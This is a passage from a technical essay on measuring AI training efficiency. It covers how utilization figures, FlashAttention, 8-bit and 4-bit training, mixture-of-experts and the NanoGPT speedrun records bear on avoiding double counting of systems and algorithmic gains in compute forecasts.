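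The commenter's claim that MFU varies less than twofold is wrong for the whole table, where MFU ranges from about 19% to 56%, nearly threefold. Among runs with thousands of chips, it still varies by more than 2.5 times. The claim is correct for the five results on the list, since 55% is 1.8 times 30%, but the lowest result, Megatron-LM's 30%, comes from a single GPU, which doesn't have to wait for other chips. The commenter's broader point holds up better. MFU roughly doubled between GPT-3 and the good runs of 2022 to 2024, but Beam in 2026 is back near GPT-3's level.

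That isn't enough to establish a decline, because the runs differ in many other ways. Beam, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which need fewer operations per token but usually keep chips less busy. A developer may accept the lower MFU because this design still produces a better model for the money. PaLM was trained on Google's TPUs. Another commenter on Byrnes's post estimates, with low confidence, that TPUs reach about 95% of peak on pure matrix multiplication, compared with 60% for GPUs.

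MFU also varies between stages of a single project. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a European language model, reports an average of about 21% over a 23-day training stage on up to 512 GPUs, with 31% in the best stretches. In the next stage, on 64 GPUs, the average fell to about 8%, which the developers attribute to extra data processing and masking.

Developers also differ in how they calculate MFU. Reflection uses a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s for the GB300. For the closely related GB200, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses 2,500. It takes NVIDIA's figure for a rack of 72 chips, halves it because that figure applies only when the hardware can skip zeros, and divides by 72. Using 2,500 would lower Beam's MFU from 21% to 19%.

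Counts of the model's operations also vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, adds attention to the usual six operations per parameter:

FLOP per token ≈ 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × model width × text length

*Format-Aware Fusion* uses nearly the same formula. For its test model, with about 7.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings and texts of 8,192 tokens, attention accounts for 12.9 billion of the 57.9 billion operations per token. Leaving attention out of the count would lower the stated MFU by 22% without changing the speed of training. Differences like these are larger than the 10% yearly trend that Epoch AI looked for, so a trend fitted to a couple of dozen reported figures is weak evidence either way.

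### Why flat utilization can hide a lot of work

From GPT-3 to Beam, the useful work delivered by each chip rose about 19-fold, but peak rates rose 18-fold, so MFU hardly changed. Byrnes argues that keeping MFU level takes constant effort as chips get faster and developers divide training among more of them. A company whose MFU stays the same from one year to the next appears to have increased its compute but made no progress in software.

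New chips can lower MFU because memory speeds up less than arithmetic (about 1.7-fold against 3.2-fold from the A100 to the H100). Suppose a training step runs at 50% MFU on A100s and spends 70% of its time limited by arithmetic and 30% limited by memory. If the developer moves the same software to H100s, the new step time, as a fraction of the old, is:

0.7 ÷ 3.17 + 0.3 ÷ 1.675 = 0.40

The step runs 2.5 times as fast, but the peak is 3.17 times as high, so MFU falls from 50% to about 39%.

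Larger clusters add losses of their own. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that communication takes roughly 10–15% of the time on 64 GPUs when each chip stores only part of the model and has to collect the rest from the others. It puts the idle time from pipelining at 15–25% with four stages. In a pipeline, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers, and small portions of the batch pass from one group to the next. The last group has nothing to do until the first portion arrives, and the first group runs out of work before the others finish. With p stages and m portions, the idle share is:

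(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With four stages and 12 portions, the chips are idle for 3/15 of the time, or 20%. If the developer doubles the cluster by adding a second copy of the pipeline but keeps the batch size the same, each copy gets only six portions and the idle share rises to 3/9, or 33%. The chips are then busy 67% of the time instead of 80%, which reduces MFU by a further sixth.

Together, the new chips and the larger cluster bring MFU in this example down from 50% to about 33%. Engineers might recover the loss by combining kernels so that less data passes through memory, and by rearranging the pipeline. If they get back to 50%, the observed change is zero, but training is about 1.5 times as fast as it would be with the old software:

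observed change = loss from moving the old software × gain from the new software

1.0 = 0.66 × 1.52

In a similar hypothetical from Byrnes, a company's utilization falls from 60% to 40% after it buys more chips, and clever programming then restores it to 60%. He would credit the recovery to compute growth, since someone who calls it a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts the extra chips is likely to count the same gain twice.

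The table of reported MFU shows only the observed change. Measuring the counterfactual contribution of new software would require running old software on a new cluster at full scale. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for that, but some narrower comparisons show the effect of making one part of the software worse. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that assigning jobs to machines at random on a 512-GPU cluster can slow training two- to threefold through network congestion. In Beam's case, replacing one normalization kernel that interfered with communication cut step time by 10%.

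These comparisons suggest that the counterfactual contribution is well above zero, but they can't be combined into a yearly rate. The random-placement figure is a worst case that a competent team would avoid from the start, and the Beam figure covers a single kernel.

Cluster size explains only part of the variation in reported MFU. *Deep Ignorance* reached 56% on 128 H100s and Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on 16,000, which is consistent with larger clusters lowering MFU. But the Mecellem runs reached only about 20% on at most 400 H100s. Their models had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and small models often leave each chip with too little work between exchanges of data.

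### The assumption of 1.35× a year

In a 2023 interactive forecasting model, Epoch AI assumed that efficiency would improve much faster than the record shows. The model estimates when developers will have enough effective compute for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution. It projects the FLOP/s of top GPUs and multiplies the result by a factor for "hardware specialization", which includes changes in parallelism, memory optimization and quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits).

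The factor's growth rate came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, not measurements. The model draws the rate from a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year (about 1.26×) and a mean of 0.13 (about 1.35×). The middle 80% runs from about 1.1× to 1.8×. The model limits the total gain to 250×, partly because Google's first TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as contemporary GPUs without special features for AI. The limit is therefore based more on chip design than on kernels.

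(In a later analysis, Epoch AI also gives 1.35× a year for hardware price-performance. That is a different quantity, and the match is a coincidence.)

Utilization alone has grown much more slowly than 1.35× a year. It could not have sustained that rate for long, since it would have risen from PaLM's 46% in 2022 to over 100% within three years. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 1.1× a year, with a 90% interval that has an upper bound of 1.2×.

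Shorter number formats support the assumption better, since they raise the peak itself. Developers have begun to use even 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA pretrained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with a 4-bit recipe throughout. As a test, it also switched a copy of the model to 8-bit arithmetic after 19 trillion tokens and trained it to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved but accuracy on tasks did not, so the lower precision seems to have done little harm.

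But a higher peak does not always make training much faster. Chips training Llama 4 in 8-bit arithmetic each performed about as many operations per second as the same kind of chip did when training Llama 3.1 in 16-bit. Llama 4 used twice as many chips and a mixture-of-experts design, which may have cancelled much of the benefit of the lower precision.

Epoch AI's decomposition allows a rough check on the combined gains. Chip speed, which includes changes of format, grew 1.41× a year and utilization perhaps 1.1×, so useful operations per chip grew about 1.55× a year. If specialization supplied 1.35× of that, all other chip improvements supplied only about 1.15× a year. This is hard to reconcile with the 30% yearly growth in FLOP per dollar that Byrnes quotes from Epoch AI, especially since chips have become more expensive.

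The counterfactual contribution could still have been as high as 1.35× a year. With MFU flat, that would mean old software lost about 45% of its utilization every two years as chips changed and clusters grew, a steeper loss than in the example above. Even then, the forecasting model should use the *observed* change in efficiency rather than 1.35×, because the model multiplies this factor by growth in peak FLOP/s to find how much computation developers will have. Apart from format changes, the record supports a factor between 1.0× and 1.1× a year. Even 1.1× could continue for only about nine years from a starting point of 40%, because utilization can't exceed 100%.

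## How can a systems improvement be counted exactly once?

To count a systems improvement once, a forecaster has to measure efficiency per unit of the same resource that the compute term measures. A faster kernel counts as more compute if compute is measured in FLOP, because it lets the chips do more FLOP in the same time, and as higher efficiency if compute is measured in chip time. Both schemes give the same total. A forecaster who measures compute in FLOP but efficiency per unit of chip time counts the kernel twice. This mistake is easy to make because people call both kinds of efficiency "algorithmic progress".

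### Two ways to divide effective compute

The effective compute of a training run is a product of four factors:

effective compute = chip-hours × peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU × effective FLOP per FLOP

The last factor covers better algorithms and better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the usual scheme, which groups the first three factors as training compute:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency per FLOP

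The alternative moves MFU to the other side:

effective compute = chip time × efficiency per unit of chip time

Chip time here means chip-hours weighted by peak rate, so an hour on an H100 counts as 7.9 hours on the older V100 (989 ÷ 125). It reflects what a developer buys or rents more closely than a FLOP count does, since a chip waiting for data performs no FLOP but still costs money.

A forum estimate from about 2024 applies both schemes to GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days. The estimate asks what OpenAI would have needed four years later to train an equally good model, and multiplies six guesses:

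- 2.5× from a better transformer design and training recipe
- 2.5× from mixture-of-experts
- 3.5× from methods OpenAI had not published
- 3× from Chinchilla scaling
- 2.2× from better data
- 2.5× from higher utilization and shorter number formats

Sampling from a range around each guess gives a median reduction of 170× in FLOP and 414× in hardware. (The guesses are themselves medians, so they multiply to slightly different totals.)

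| | GPT-3 in 2020 | Equally good model, about 2024 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.14×10²³ | 1.8×10²¹ | 170× |
| Chip time (H100-hours at 16-bit peak) | 449,000 | 1,080 | 414× |
| Useful FLOP as a share of 16-bit peak | 20% | 48% | |

The two reductions differ by a factor of 2.4, which is the systems gain. In the FLOP scheme it is part of compute, and in the chip-time scheme it is part of efficiency.

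That factor is better supported than either total because it is consistent with the MFU of real training runs, whereas the 3.5× for unpublished methods is a guess. But the gain is hard to repeat, because another 2.4× would take useful work to 115% of the 16-bit peak, which is possible only with shorter number formats. Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting assumptions, including the 1.35× a year for hardware specialization, would give reductions of 28× and 93× over the same four years. The ratio between them is a systems gain of 3.3×.

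### Amodei's compute multiplier

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, measures efficiency gains in a third resource, money. For example, an innovation with a "compute multiplier" of 2× lets a developer reach 40% on a set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. The innovation can be a better architecture or a more efficient way of running the model on the hardware, and he writes that new generations of hardware have the same effect. He reports that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and occasionally about 10×.

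Amodei recalls that his team estimated algorithmic progress at 1.68× a year in 2020, which matches Hernandez and Brown's estimate. He says that progress has probably sped up since then and that the old figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. He guesses that the rate is now about 4× a year, but doesn't say how much of that comes from each source.

This makes the 4× figure risky to combine with others. Suppose a forecaster multiplies it by Epoch AI's 5× yearly growth in training compute and concludes that effective compute grows 20× a year. If the 4× includes cheaper chips, and chips improve at Epoch AI's rate of 1.49× a year per dollar, the forecaster has counted that improvement twice. Dividing it out once leaves about 13× a year. Removing any utilization growth included in the 4× would lower the result further.

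Other writers treat Amodei's figure as if it were about FLOP. Epoch AI says its FLOP-based estimates of software progress corroborate his. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts Amodei's multipliers next to gains measured in FLOP and, when quoting him, expands "CM's" to "compute-equivalent multipliers".

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Amodei is probably counting some gains twice. At 4× a year, progress would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, and Byrnes thinks even a generous reading of Amodei's essay implies at least 3,000×. He attributes less than 10× to changes in the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Better data and longer contexts could explain some of the rest, but he suspects much of it comes from systems work that is also counted in figures for compute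 growth.

One of his examples is the company whose utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips and then recovers. If the company doubled its chips, the full account would be:

2 (chips) × 0.67 (lost utilization) × 1.5 (recovery) = 2

Someone who records the new chips and the engineers' 1.5× but forgets the loss will get 3×. In Byrnes's other example, a company buys chips that support a shorter number format, and its staff then get training to work in that format, which makes training 1.3× cheaper. Byrnes would count this gain as hardware progress because the new chips' higher peak rate per dollar is already counted there.

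Several commenters disagreed with Byrnes. One pointed out that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate, not the rate for all seven years. Byrnes changed his wording but doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements to find. Another commenter had always assumed that compute multipliers include better data, which would make 4× easier to believe. Byrnes doesn't think Amodei's wording supports that reading.

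A longer reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that Byrnes underestimates genuine algorithmic progress, which would leave less for double counting to explain. It lists many innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and credits one of them, the Muon optimizer, with a gain of about 2×. It also cites Gopher, a 2021 model family from DeepMind that matched two 2023 families on one benchmark with roughly a tenth of the compute. That comparison is weaker evidence for algorithms because, according to Byrnes, Gopher's training data had about 20 times as many books.

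Byrnes shows how double counting could happen, but Amodei doesn't double count in his essay, because he never multiplies his 4× by growth in compute. He uses it to argue that the low cost of DeepSeek-V3 was unsurprising. By his estimate, a year of progress cuts costs by about 4×, and the model was somewhat weaker, which accounts for another 2×, so a reduction of 8× would be normal. This calculation compares one training cost with another, so the multiplier should be defined in money. Byrnes is more persuasive when he doubts that progress is as fast as 4× a year.

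### How 1.25× becomes 1.56×

The earlier example of 10,000 chips shows the error more simply. Better kernels raised MFU from 40% to 50%, and the developer either kept training for 100 days or trained the same model in 80. Each cell below multiplies the change in compute by the change in efficiency:

| Compute measured in | Efficiency measured per | Same 100 days | Same model and data |
|---|---|---|---|
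| FLOP | FLOP | 1.25 × 1.00 = 1.25 | 1.00 × 1.00 = 1.00 |
| Chip time | Unit of chip time | 1.00 × 1.25 = 1.25 | 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00 |
| FLOP | Unit of chip time | 1.25 × 1.25 = **1.56** | 1.00 × 1.25 = **1.25** |
| Chip time | FLOP | 1.00 × 1.00 = **1.00** | 0.80 × 1.00 = **0.80** |

The first two rows are correct. In the third row, the forecaster counts the kernels both as extra FLOP and as better algorithms. In the fourth, the forecaster leaves them out and concludes that a developer who trained an identical model in less time had less effective compute.

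The unit of compute must match the unit in the denominator of efficiency, so that the two cancel. Multiplying FLOP by effective FLOP per FLOP gives effective FLOP, as does multiplying dollars by effective FLOP per dollar. Multiplying FLOP by effective FLOP per chip-hour gives a meaningless product because the units don't cancel.

When compute is measured in chip time, the forecaster also has to use the same number format for every chip's peak rate, and has to enter the net change in utilization, as Byrnes's 60% example shows.

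To classify a new technique, it helps to compare two training runs that produce equally good models:

old chip time ÷ new chip time = (old FLOP ÷ new FLOP) × (new peak ÷ old peak) × (new MFU ÷ old MFU)

Here chip time means plain chip-hours. The FLOP ratio always counts as efficiency. The MFU ratio counts as compute in the FLOP scheme and as efficiency in the chip-time scheme. The peak ratio counts as compute in both schemes. However, if the forecaster fixes the peak at one number format, a gain from changing format shows up in MFU instead. If a technique makes the model worse, the comparison has to include the extra training needed to make up for it.

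| Technique | Required FLOP | Peak rate | MFU | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Same | Same | Higher | Same, for texts of equal length |
| 8-bit and 4-bit training | Same | Higher | Usually lower | Nearly the same if training stays stable |
| Mixture-of-experts | Lower | Same | Often lower | Equal quality for fewer FLOP |
| Sparse attention | Lower | Same | Depends on the kernel | Can be worse |
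| Optimizers with extra work per step | Lower overall | Same | Slightly lower | Equal quality in fewer steps |

### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is the clearest case of a pure systems gain. Attention compares every word in a text with every other, so a text of N words produces an N × N matrix of scores. Softmax then turns each row into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of those exponentials. Standard software writes the whole matrix to the chip's main memory and reads it back, which takes much longer than the arithmetic.

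Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, instead process the matrix in blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the processors. The difficulty is that softmax needs the total for a whole row, while the kernel sees only one block at a time. The kernel therefore keeps the largest score so far (m₁) and a running total of exponentials (ℓ₁). When a new block arrives with its own maximum m₂ and total ℓ₂, the kernel combines them:

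m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) × ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) × ℓ₂

It rescales its partial results to match, so the answer after the last block is the same as the standard one. In the backward pass, it recomputes the scores instead of fetching them from memory.

Dao and colleagues measured both versions on an A100, using the attention of a medium-sized GPT-2 model:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
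|---|---|---|
| Operations (billion) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but finishes 5.7 times as fast. An analyst who counted every operation the chip performs would record a small loss of efficiency. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) excludes recomputed operations, so it rises by the same factor as the speed.

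The gain for a whole training run is smaller, because attention is only part of the work. If attention takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the run speeds up by:

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

With f = 20% and s = 5.7, the whole run speeds up by only 1.2×. Dao and colleagues report whole-run gains of 15% for the language model BERT-large over the existing speed record, and 3× for GPT-2 over common, less optimized software. An account of training compute should use such whole-run figures, measured against the software the developer would otherwise have used.

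In later versions, too, the kernel speeds up more than the training run. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports a kernel 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as the original, but training at most 1.3 times as fast. *FlashAttention-4* reaches 1,605 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, or 71% of its 16-bit peak, which leaves less to gain. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improves on it by an average of 7.3% across 24 settings. The new kernel is 1.5% slower in the forward pass of causal attention, in which each word can use only earlier words, as in most language models. It also approximates some exponentials, so a careful comparison would include a check that training quality stays the same.

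FlashAttention can also improve the model indirectly by making it practical to train on longer texts. Dao and colleagues used longer texts to lower GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.7. That improvement counts as efficiency per FLOP, after allowing for the extra attention arithmetic. The speed-up itself is still counted wherever the forecaster counts MFU.

Josephson's estimate shows how easily a systems gain can be counted in the wrong category. He reports that layer normalization, rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) and FlashAttention together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5× in a small model. In the underlying experiments, Sanderson and colleagues measured separate gains of 1.84×, 1.87× and 1.06×, respectively. The first two multiply to 3.4×, so FlashAttention added almost nothing. Even its 1.06× is probably noise, because FlashAttention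 computes exact attention and so shouldn't change how many steps the model needs.

FlashAttention cut training time by a factor of 1.28, which the 3.5× figure doesn't include. If the other two changes don't affect speed, the combined gain per unit of chip time would be about 4.4×.

### 8-bit and 4-bit training

In the previous section's example, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic doubled the peak rate but made training only 1.3 times as fast, so MFU fell from 40% to 26%. In the FLOP scheme, compute rises 1.3×. The chip-time scheme gives the same answer with either peak:

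- With the 8-bit peak, chip time doubles and efficiency falls to 0.65, and 2 × 0.65 = 1.3.
- With the 16-bit peak throughout, chip time stays the same and efficiency rises to 1.3.

A forecaster who multiplies the doubled chip speed from one source by the 1.3× efficiency gain from another will get 2.6×, a worse error than the 1.56× above. The GPT-3 estimate avoids this by using 16-bit peak speeds for all hardware and counting 8-bit training as an efficiency gain.

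Lower precision can also make each operation less useful. If the 8-bit model needs 5% more tokens to become as good as the 16-bit one, the net gain is 1.3 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.24×.

Real kernels rarely get the full benefit of the higher peak. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention-3 runs at up to 740 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and nearly 1,200 trillion in 8-bit on an H100. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles the peak but raises the speed only 1.6×, so utilization falls from about 75% to 61%.

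In 4-bit arithmetic the peak rises fourfold, but *Attn-QAT* (2026) finds that much of this advantage disappears in attention on a B200, where exponentials are already a bottleneck. Converting the softmax weights to 4-bit adds work at exactly that point. The developers of Attn-QAT therefore got speed-ups only by using 4-bit arithmetic for the first of attention's two matrix multiplications and 8-bit or 16-bit for the second. (Theirs is a kernel for running models rather than training them, but the chip imposes the same limit on exponentials in training.)

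Systems gains don't always multiply. When the GPT-3 estimate appeared, FlashAttention-2 didn't support 8-bit training, so a developer had to choose between the two, which offered gains of roughly similar size. Multiplying those gains would have counted a speed-up that nobody could get.

### Mixture-of-experts and hardware-aware attention

Sanderson and colleagues give two examples of efficiency gains from mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion parameters, matches the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5× per FLOP. The earlier Switch Transformer trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model with the same FLOP per token.

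Suppose a developer gets the 2.5× gain per FLOP, but MFU falls from 40% to 30%. With the same chips for the same number of days, the developer does 0.75 times as many FLOP, each worth 2.5 times as much, so effective compute rises about 1.9×. The chip-time scheme gives the same result, because chip time is unchanged and the gain per unit of chip time is about 1.9×. A forecaster who multiplies unchanged chip time by the gain per FLOP gets 2.5×, because neither number includes the lost utilization. A list of models by training compute would show a decrease for this developer.

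People label such changes differently. Amodei describes DeepSeek-V3's innovations as mostly about "engineering efficiency", and singles out its handling of the key-value cache and its use of mixture-of-experts. Sanderson and colleagues list the model's latent attention, mixture-of-experts design and mixed-precision training as algorithmic advances. Both descriptions are reasonable, so we can't tell from the label whether a gain belongs in the FLOP ratio or the MFU ratio.

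The key-value cache stores intermediate results for earlier words so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new word, but it takes up a lot of memory and is slow to read. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, shrinks the cache by letting all of a layer's attention heads, which process the text in parallel, share one set of stored results. Sanderson and colleagues report that in the original tests this hardly changed training time (13.0 microseconds per token instead of 13.2) and made predictions slightly worse, but made text generation 12 times as fast. The improvement is therefore worth about 1× in an estimate of training compute, but could be worth far more in an estimate of the cost of running models.

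Latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, compresses the stored results instead. Byrnes credits it and related methods with recovering most of the lost quality while keeping the cache small. He also notes that the original transformer could in principle read texts of any length, but that its memory demands would eventually push utilization close to zero. At that point the old method is no longer a usable baseline, and the gain from replacing it can look arbitrarily large. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* similarly argues that much systems work makes larger models practical rather than making existing ones cheaper. Such an improvement has a meaningful multiplier only for a task that the old method could have done at a reasonable cost.

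Sparse attention changes several terms at once. It reduces FLOP, but scattered memory accesses can waste the saving unless the pattern of skipped words suits the chip. Sanderson and colleagues derive the upper end of their 4.8–7× estimate from a design that ran 9 times as fast in the forward pass and 6 times as fast in the backward pass. These speed-ups are for attention alone, and they combine to about 6.8× if the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass. In the earlier example of a model reading texts of 8,192 tokens, attention made up 22% of the operations. If it also took 22% of the time, the whole run would speed up by only 1.2×. The gain would be much larger for very long texts, where attention takes up most of the run.

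Model quality can change too. In the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' two test models, ordinary attention needed about half as many steps to reach the best loss that sparse attention achieved. At that scale, sparse attention would have had to make each step nearly twice as fast to reach that loss in the same time.

### Optimizers that do extra work

An optimizer is the rule that turns error signals into changes to the model's parameters. The Muon optimizer does extra matrix multiplications at each step to compute better changes, so training takes fewer steps. The 6ND formula doesn't count this extra arithmetic or any other optimizer work.

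Suppose an optimizer halves the number of steps but makes each step 10% longer, entirely through extra arithmetic. An analyst who estimates FLOPs as 6ND finds a gain of 2× per FLOP and a fall in MFU from 40% to 36%. An analyst who counts every operation with a profiler finds a gain of 1.82× and no change in utilization. Chip time falls by a factor of 1.82 in both accounts, which differ only in which operations count as FLOPs. A forecaster can use either account, but combining the 2× from the first with the unchanged utilization from the second would overstate the saving in chip time.

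### Why joint design has no unique split

When a gain needs both a new chip and new software, it can still be counted once, but there's no single correct way to divide the credit. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that each generation of NVIDIA chips adds features, and that using those features is itself an optimization. For example, *FlashAttention-2* predicted that its kernel would run another 1.5 to 2 times as fast on the H100 by using that chip's new instructions. FlashAttention-3, a new kernel written to use them, achieved about that much.

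Suppose a new chip doubles training speed in 16-bit arithmetic and also supports 8-bit arithmetic, which the old chip doesn't. Software for 8-bit training adds another 1.3× on the new chip and nothing on the old one:

| Training speed | 16-bit software | 8-bit software |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New chip | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The total gain is 2.6×, but the shares depend on which change comes first. The percentages below are shares of the logarithm of the total:

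| Order | Credit to chip | Credit to software |
|---|---|---|
| Chip first | 2.0× (73%) | 1.3× (27%) |
| Software first | 2.6× (100%) | 1.0× (0%) |
| Average of the two | 2.28× (86%) | 1.14× (14%) |

This is essentially Byrnes's second example. He credits the whole gain to hardware, as in the second row. A manager at the company, who already has the new chips and sees what the staff add, would use the first row. Each row multiplies to 2.6×, but multiplying the chip's 2.6× from the second row by the software's 1.3× from the first gives 3.4×, which counts the software gain twice.

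The last row is the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. Shapley values always add up to the total, but they depend on how the analyst groups the factors. Suppose the 8-bit software has two parts, fast kernels and a training recipe that keeps the model stable, and neither helps without the other. Counting them as separate factors raises software's combined share from 14% to 18%.

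A forecaster who only wants total effective compute can use the 2.6× and ignore how it is split between chips and software. For other questions, the four measured speeds are more useful than any average. The new software gives a 1.3× speedup to a developer who already has the new chips and no speedup to one who can't get them, so the Shapley figure of 1.14× is wrong for both.

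## How much faster does training get on unchanged hardware, and how much of that is systems work?

On the same eight H100 chips, the time to train a small language model to a fixed quality fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 6.7 seconds in October 2026. Most of this 400-fold speed-up comes from needing fewer operations. Better use of the chips accounts for at most about 3×, and probably much less. Systems work seems to have contributed more between 2019 and 2024, and it may still matter more on large clusters than on eight chips.

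When a contest fixes the chips and the target quality and measures elapsed time, a better optimizer and a better kernel each count once, because both shorten the run. A FLOP-based estimate would miss the kernel improvement. However, the total speedup alone doesn't show how much came from each.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) sets out the rules of the best-documented contest of this kind. Entrants train a language model on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, until its loss on held-out text is 3.28 or lower. They must use the same stream of text but can change the architecture, optimizer, kernels and number formats. A replication of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach a loss of 3.28.

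The measured time excludes compiling the code, which takes around five minutes the first time. One automatic tuning option cut about three seconds from the run but added 25 minutes of compilation, and Jordan banned it after the 21st record.

Training times vary a little even on nominally identical hardware. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of one record, reports that the code with the previous official time of about 81.8 seconds took 85.9 seconds on eight rented H100s. That 5% difference is larger than the gain from most individual records.

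The NanoGPT speedrun record reached 3 minutes in January 2025 and stayed near there until July (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*). By March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, classified the 77 records up to then by where their ideas came from. Of the total 31× speed-up, imported techniques contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6. Much of the early speed-up therefore came from catching up with published research, so its pace is a poor measure of how fast the field was advancing.

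A later analysis by METR (2026) found steady progress after this catch-up phase. From record 19 to record 82, training time fell 57%, and no single change contributed more than 8%. Each 1% reduction took very roughly 16 hours of human work, with no clear increase as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

That pattern didn't last. The record fell from 81.2 seconds in May 2026 to 39.9 seconds by October. That month, Brunborg (2026) announced a time of 6.7 seconds in *N-gram hinted language modeling*. Brunborg's method gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. This one change made training 6 times as fast, a slightly larger speedup than all the earlier records since the start of 2025 had produced together.

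### Sorting the records

Jordan and Brunborg both list the time and main changes for each record, so we can estimate how much each type of change contributed. The table covers records 2 to 46 and leaves out a change in timing rules between the two groups. Percentages are shares of the logarithm of the total speed-up.

| Type of change | Records 2–21 (45 to 2.9 minutes) | Records 22–46 (181 to 132 seconds) |
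|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | 4.2× (52%) | 1.14× (42%) |
| Mixed | 2.8× (37%) | 1.11× (32%) |
| Systems | 1.33× (10%) | 1.08× (25%) |
| Total | 15.3× | 1.37× |

The systems group includes faster communication between chips, new PyTorch versions, custom kernels and lower-precision number formats. The learning-algorithm group includes new optimizers, architecture changes and different training schedules. This classification relies on one-line descriptions, so a few records could reasonably belong in another group.

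The mixed group is the main source of uncertainty. If all of it were systems work, the systems share would be 48% for the earlier records and 58% for the later ones. Some records are mixed because they bundle unrelated changes. Record 19, for example, combined 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer with a new learning-rate schedule. In other records, the two kinds of work depend on each other. Record 12 switched from ordinary attention over 1,024 tokens to a new attention pattern over 64,000 tokens, using FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that runs unusual attention patterns efficiently. Training time fell by 30%, but the new pattern would have helped little without software that could run it fast.

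A record that looks like pure systems work can depend on an earlier algorithm. The Muon optimizer needs about 1.5 times fewer training tokens, according to Jordan, but introducing it in record 3 made training only 1.26× faster. In record 6, contributors spread Muon's extra work across the eight chips, which made training another 1.16× faster. The table lists that speedup as systems work, though it would not have been possible without Muon.

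The systems share grew from 10% to 25%, which fits METR's finding that architecture changes dominated the early records and that kernel and optimizer work picked up later.

### Checking against operation counts

The chips seem to have become barely more productive, judging by token counts. The original run used 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes, and the early 2025 record used 0.73 billion in 3 minutes. Tokens fell 13.7-fold and time fell 15-fold, so the chips processed tokens only about 1.1 times as fast.

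*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reaches the same figure by estimating the training FLOP of each record. Over 2024 to 2026, improvements that don't reduce FLOP gave only about 1.1×. AI tools made the estimates from the record logs, so they are rough. The gap between FLOP and time is larger in a parallel contest with a 350-million-parameter model. The analysis predates the 39.9-second and 6.7-second records.

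Why is 1.1× less than the 1.33× from the early systems records alone? The likely reason is that many algorithmic changes make each step slower. *modded nanoGPT WR* gives a good example. Its developers changed attention so that each token's output no longer repeats information the model already has about that token. This lowered the loss enough to drop 30 of the 1,480 training steps. On the eight H200s used for development:

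- dropping the steps saved 1.64 seconds
- the added operations cost 1.09 seconds
- the net saving was 0.55 seconds, or 0.7%

A FLOP count would show a saving of about 2%, because the added operations involve very little arithmetic. They take time mainly because they move data through memory. Part of the systems work in the speedrun therefore offsets slowdowns like this one, much as developers of large models work to keep MFU from falling.

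Algorithms that run inefficiently on the hardware also fail in the contest. The same team tried a new activation function that remained almost 10% slower after three attempts at a better kernel. Training on short sequences first should have saved about three seconds of attention time, but the software had to recompile whenever the length changed, which took longer than the time saved.

The 6.7-second record sets a firmer limit on the systems share. The 6ND formula gives 7.4×10¹⁸ FLOP for the original run. Eight H100s at their 16-bit peak could do 2.1×10¹⁹ FLOP in 45 minutes, so MFU was already about 35%, and perfect utilization would have made the run only 2.9 times as fast. In 6.7 seconds, the same chips can do at most 5.3×10¹⁶ FLOP, which is 1/140 of what the original run used.

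At least 140× of the 400× must therefore come from needing fewer operations, which is 82% of the gain on a log scale. If the new run did all its arithmetic in 8-bit, the minimum would be 70×, or 71%. Both minimums assume the record relies on little computation done before the clock starts.

### Benchmarks that fix one side

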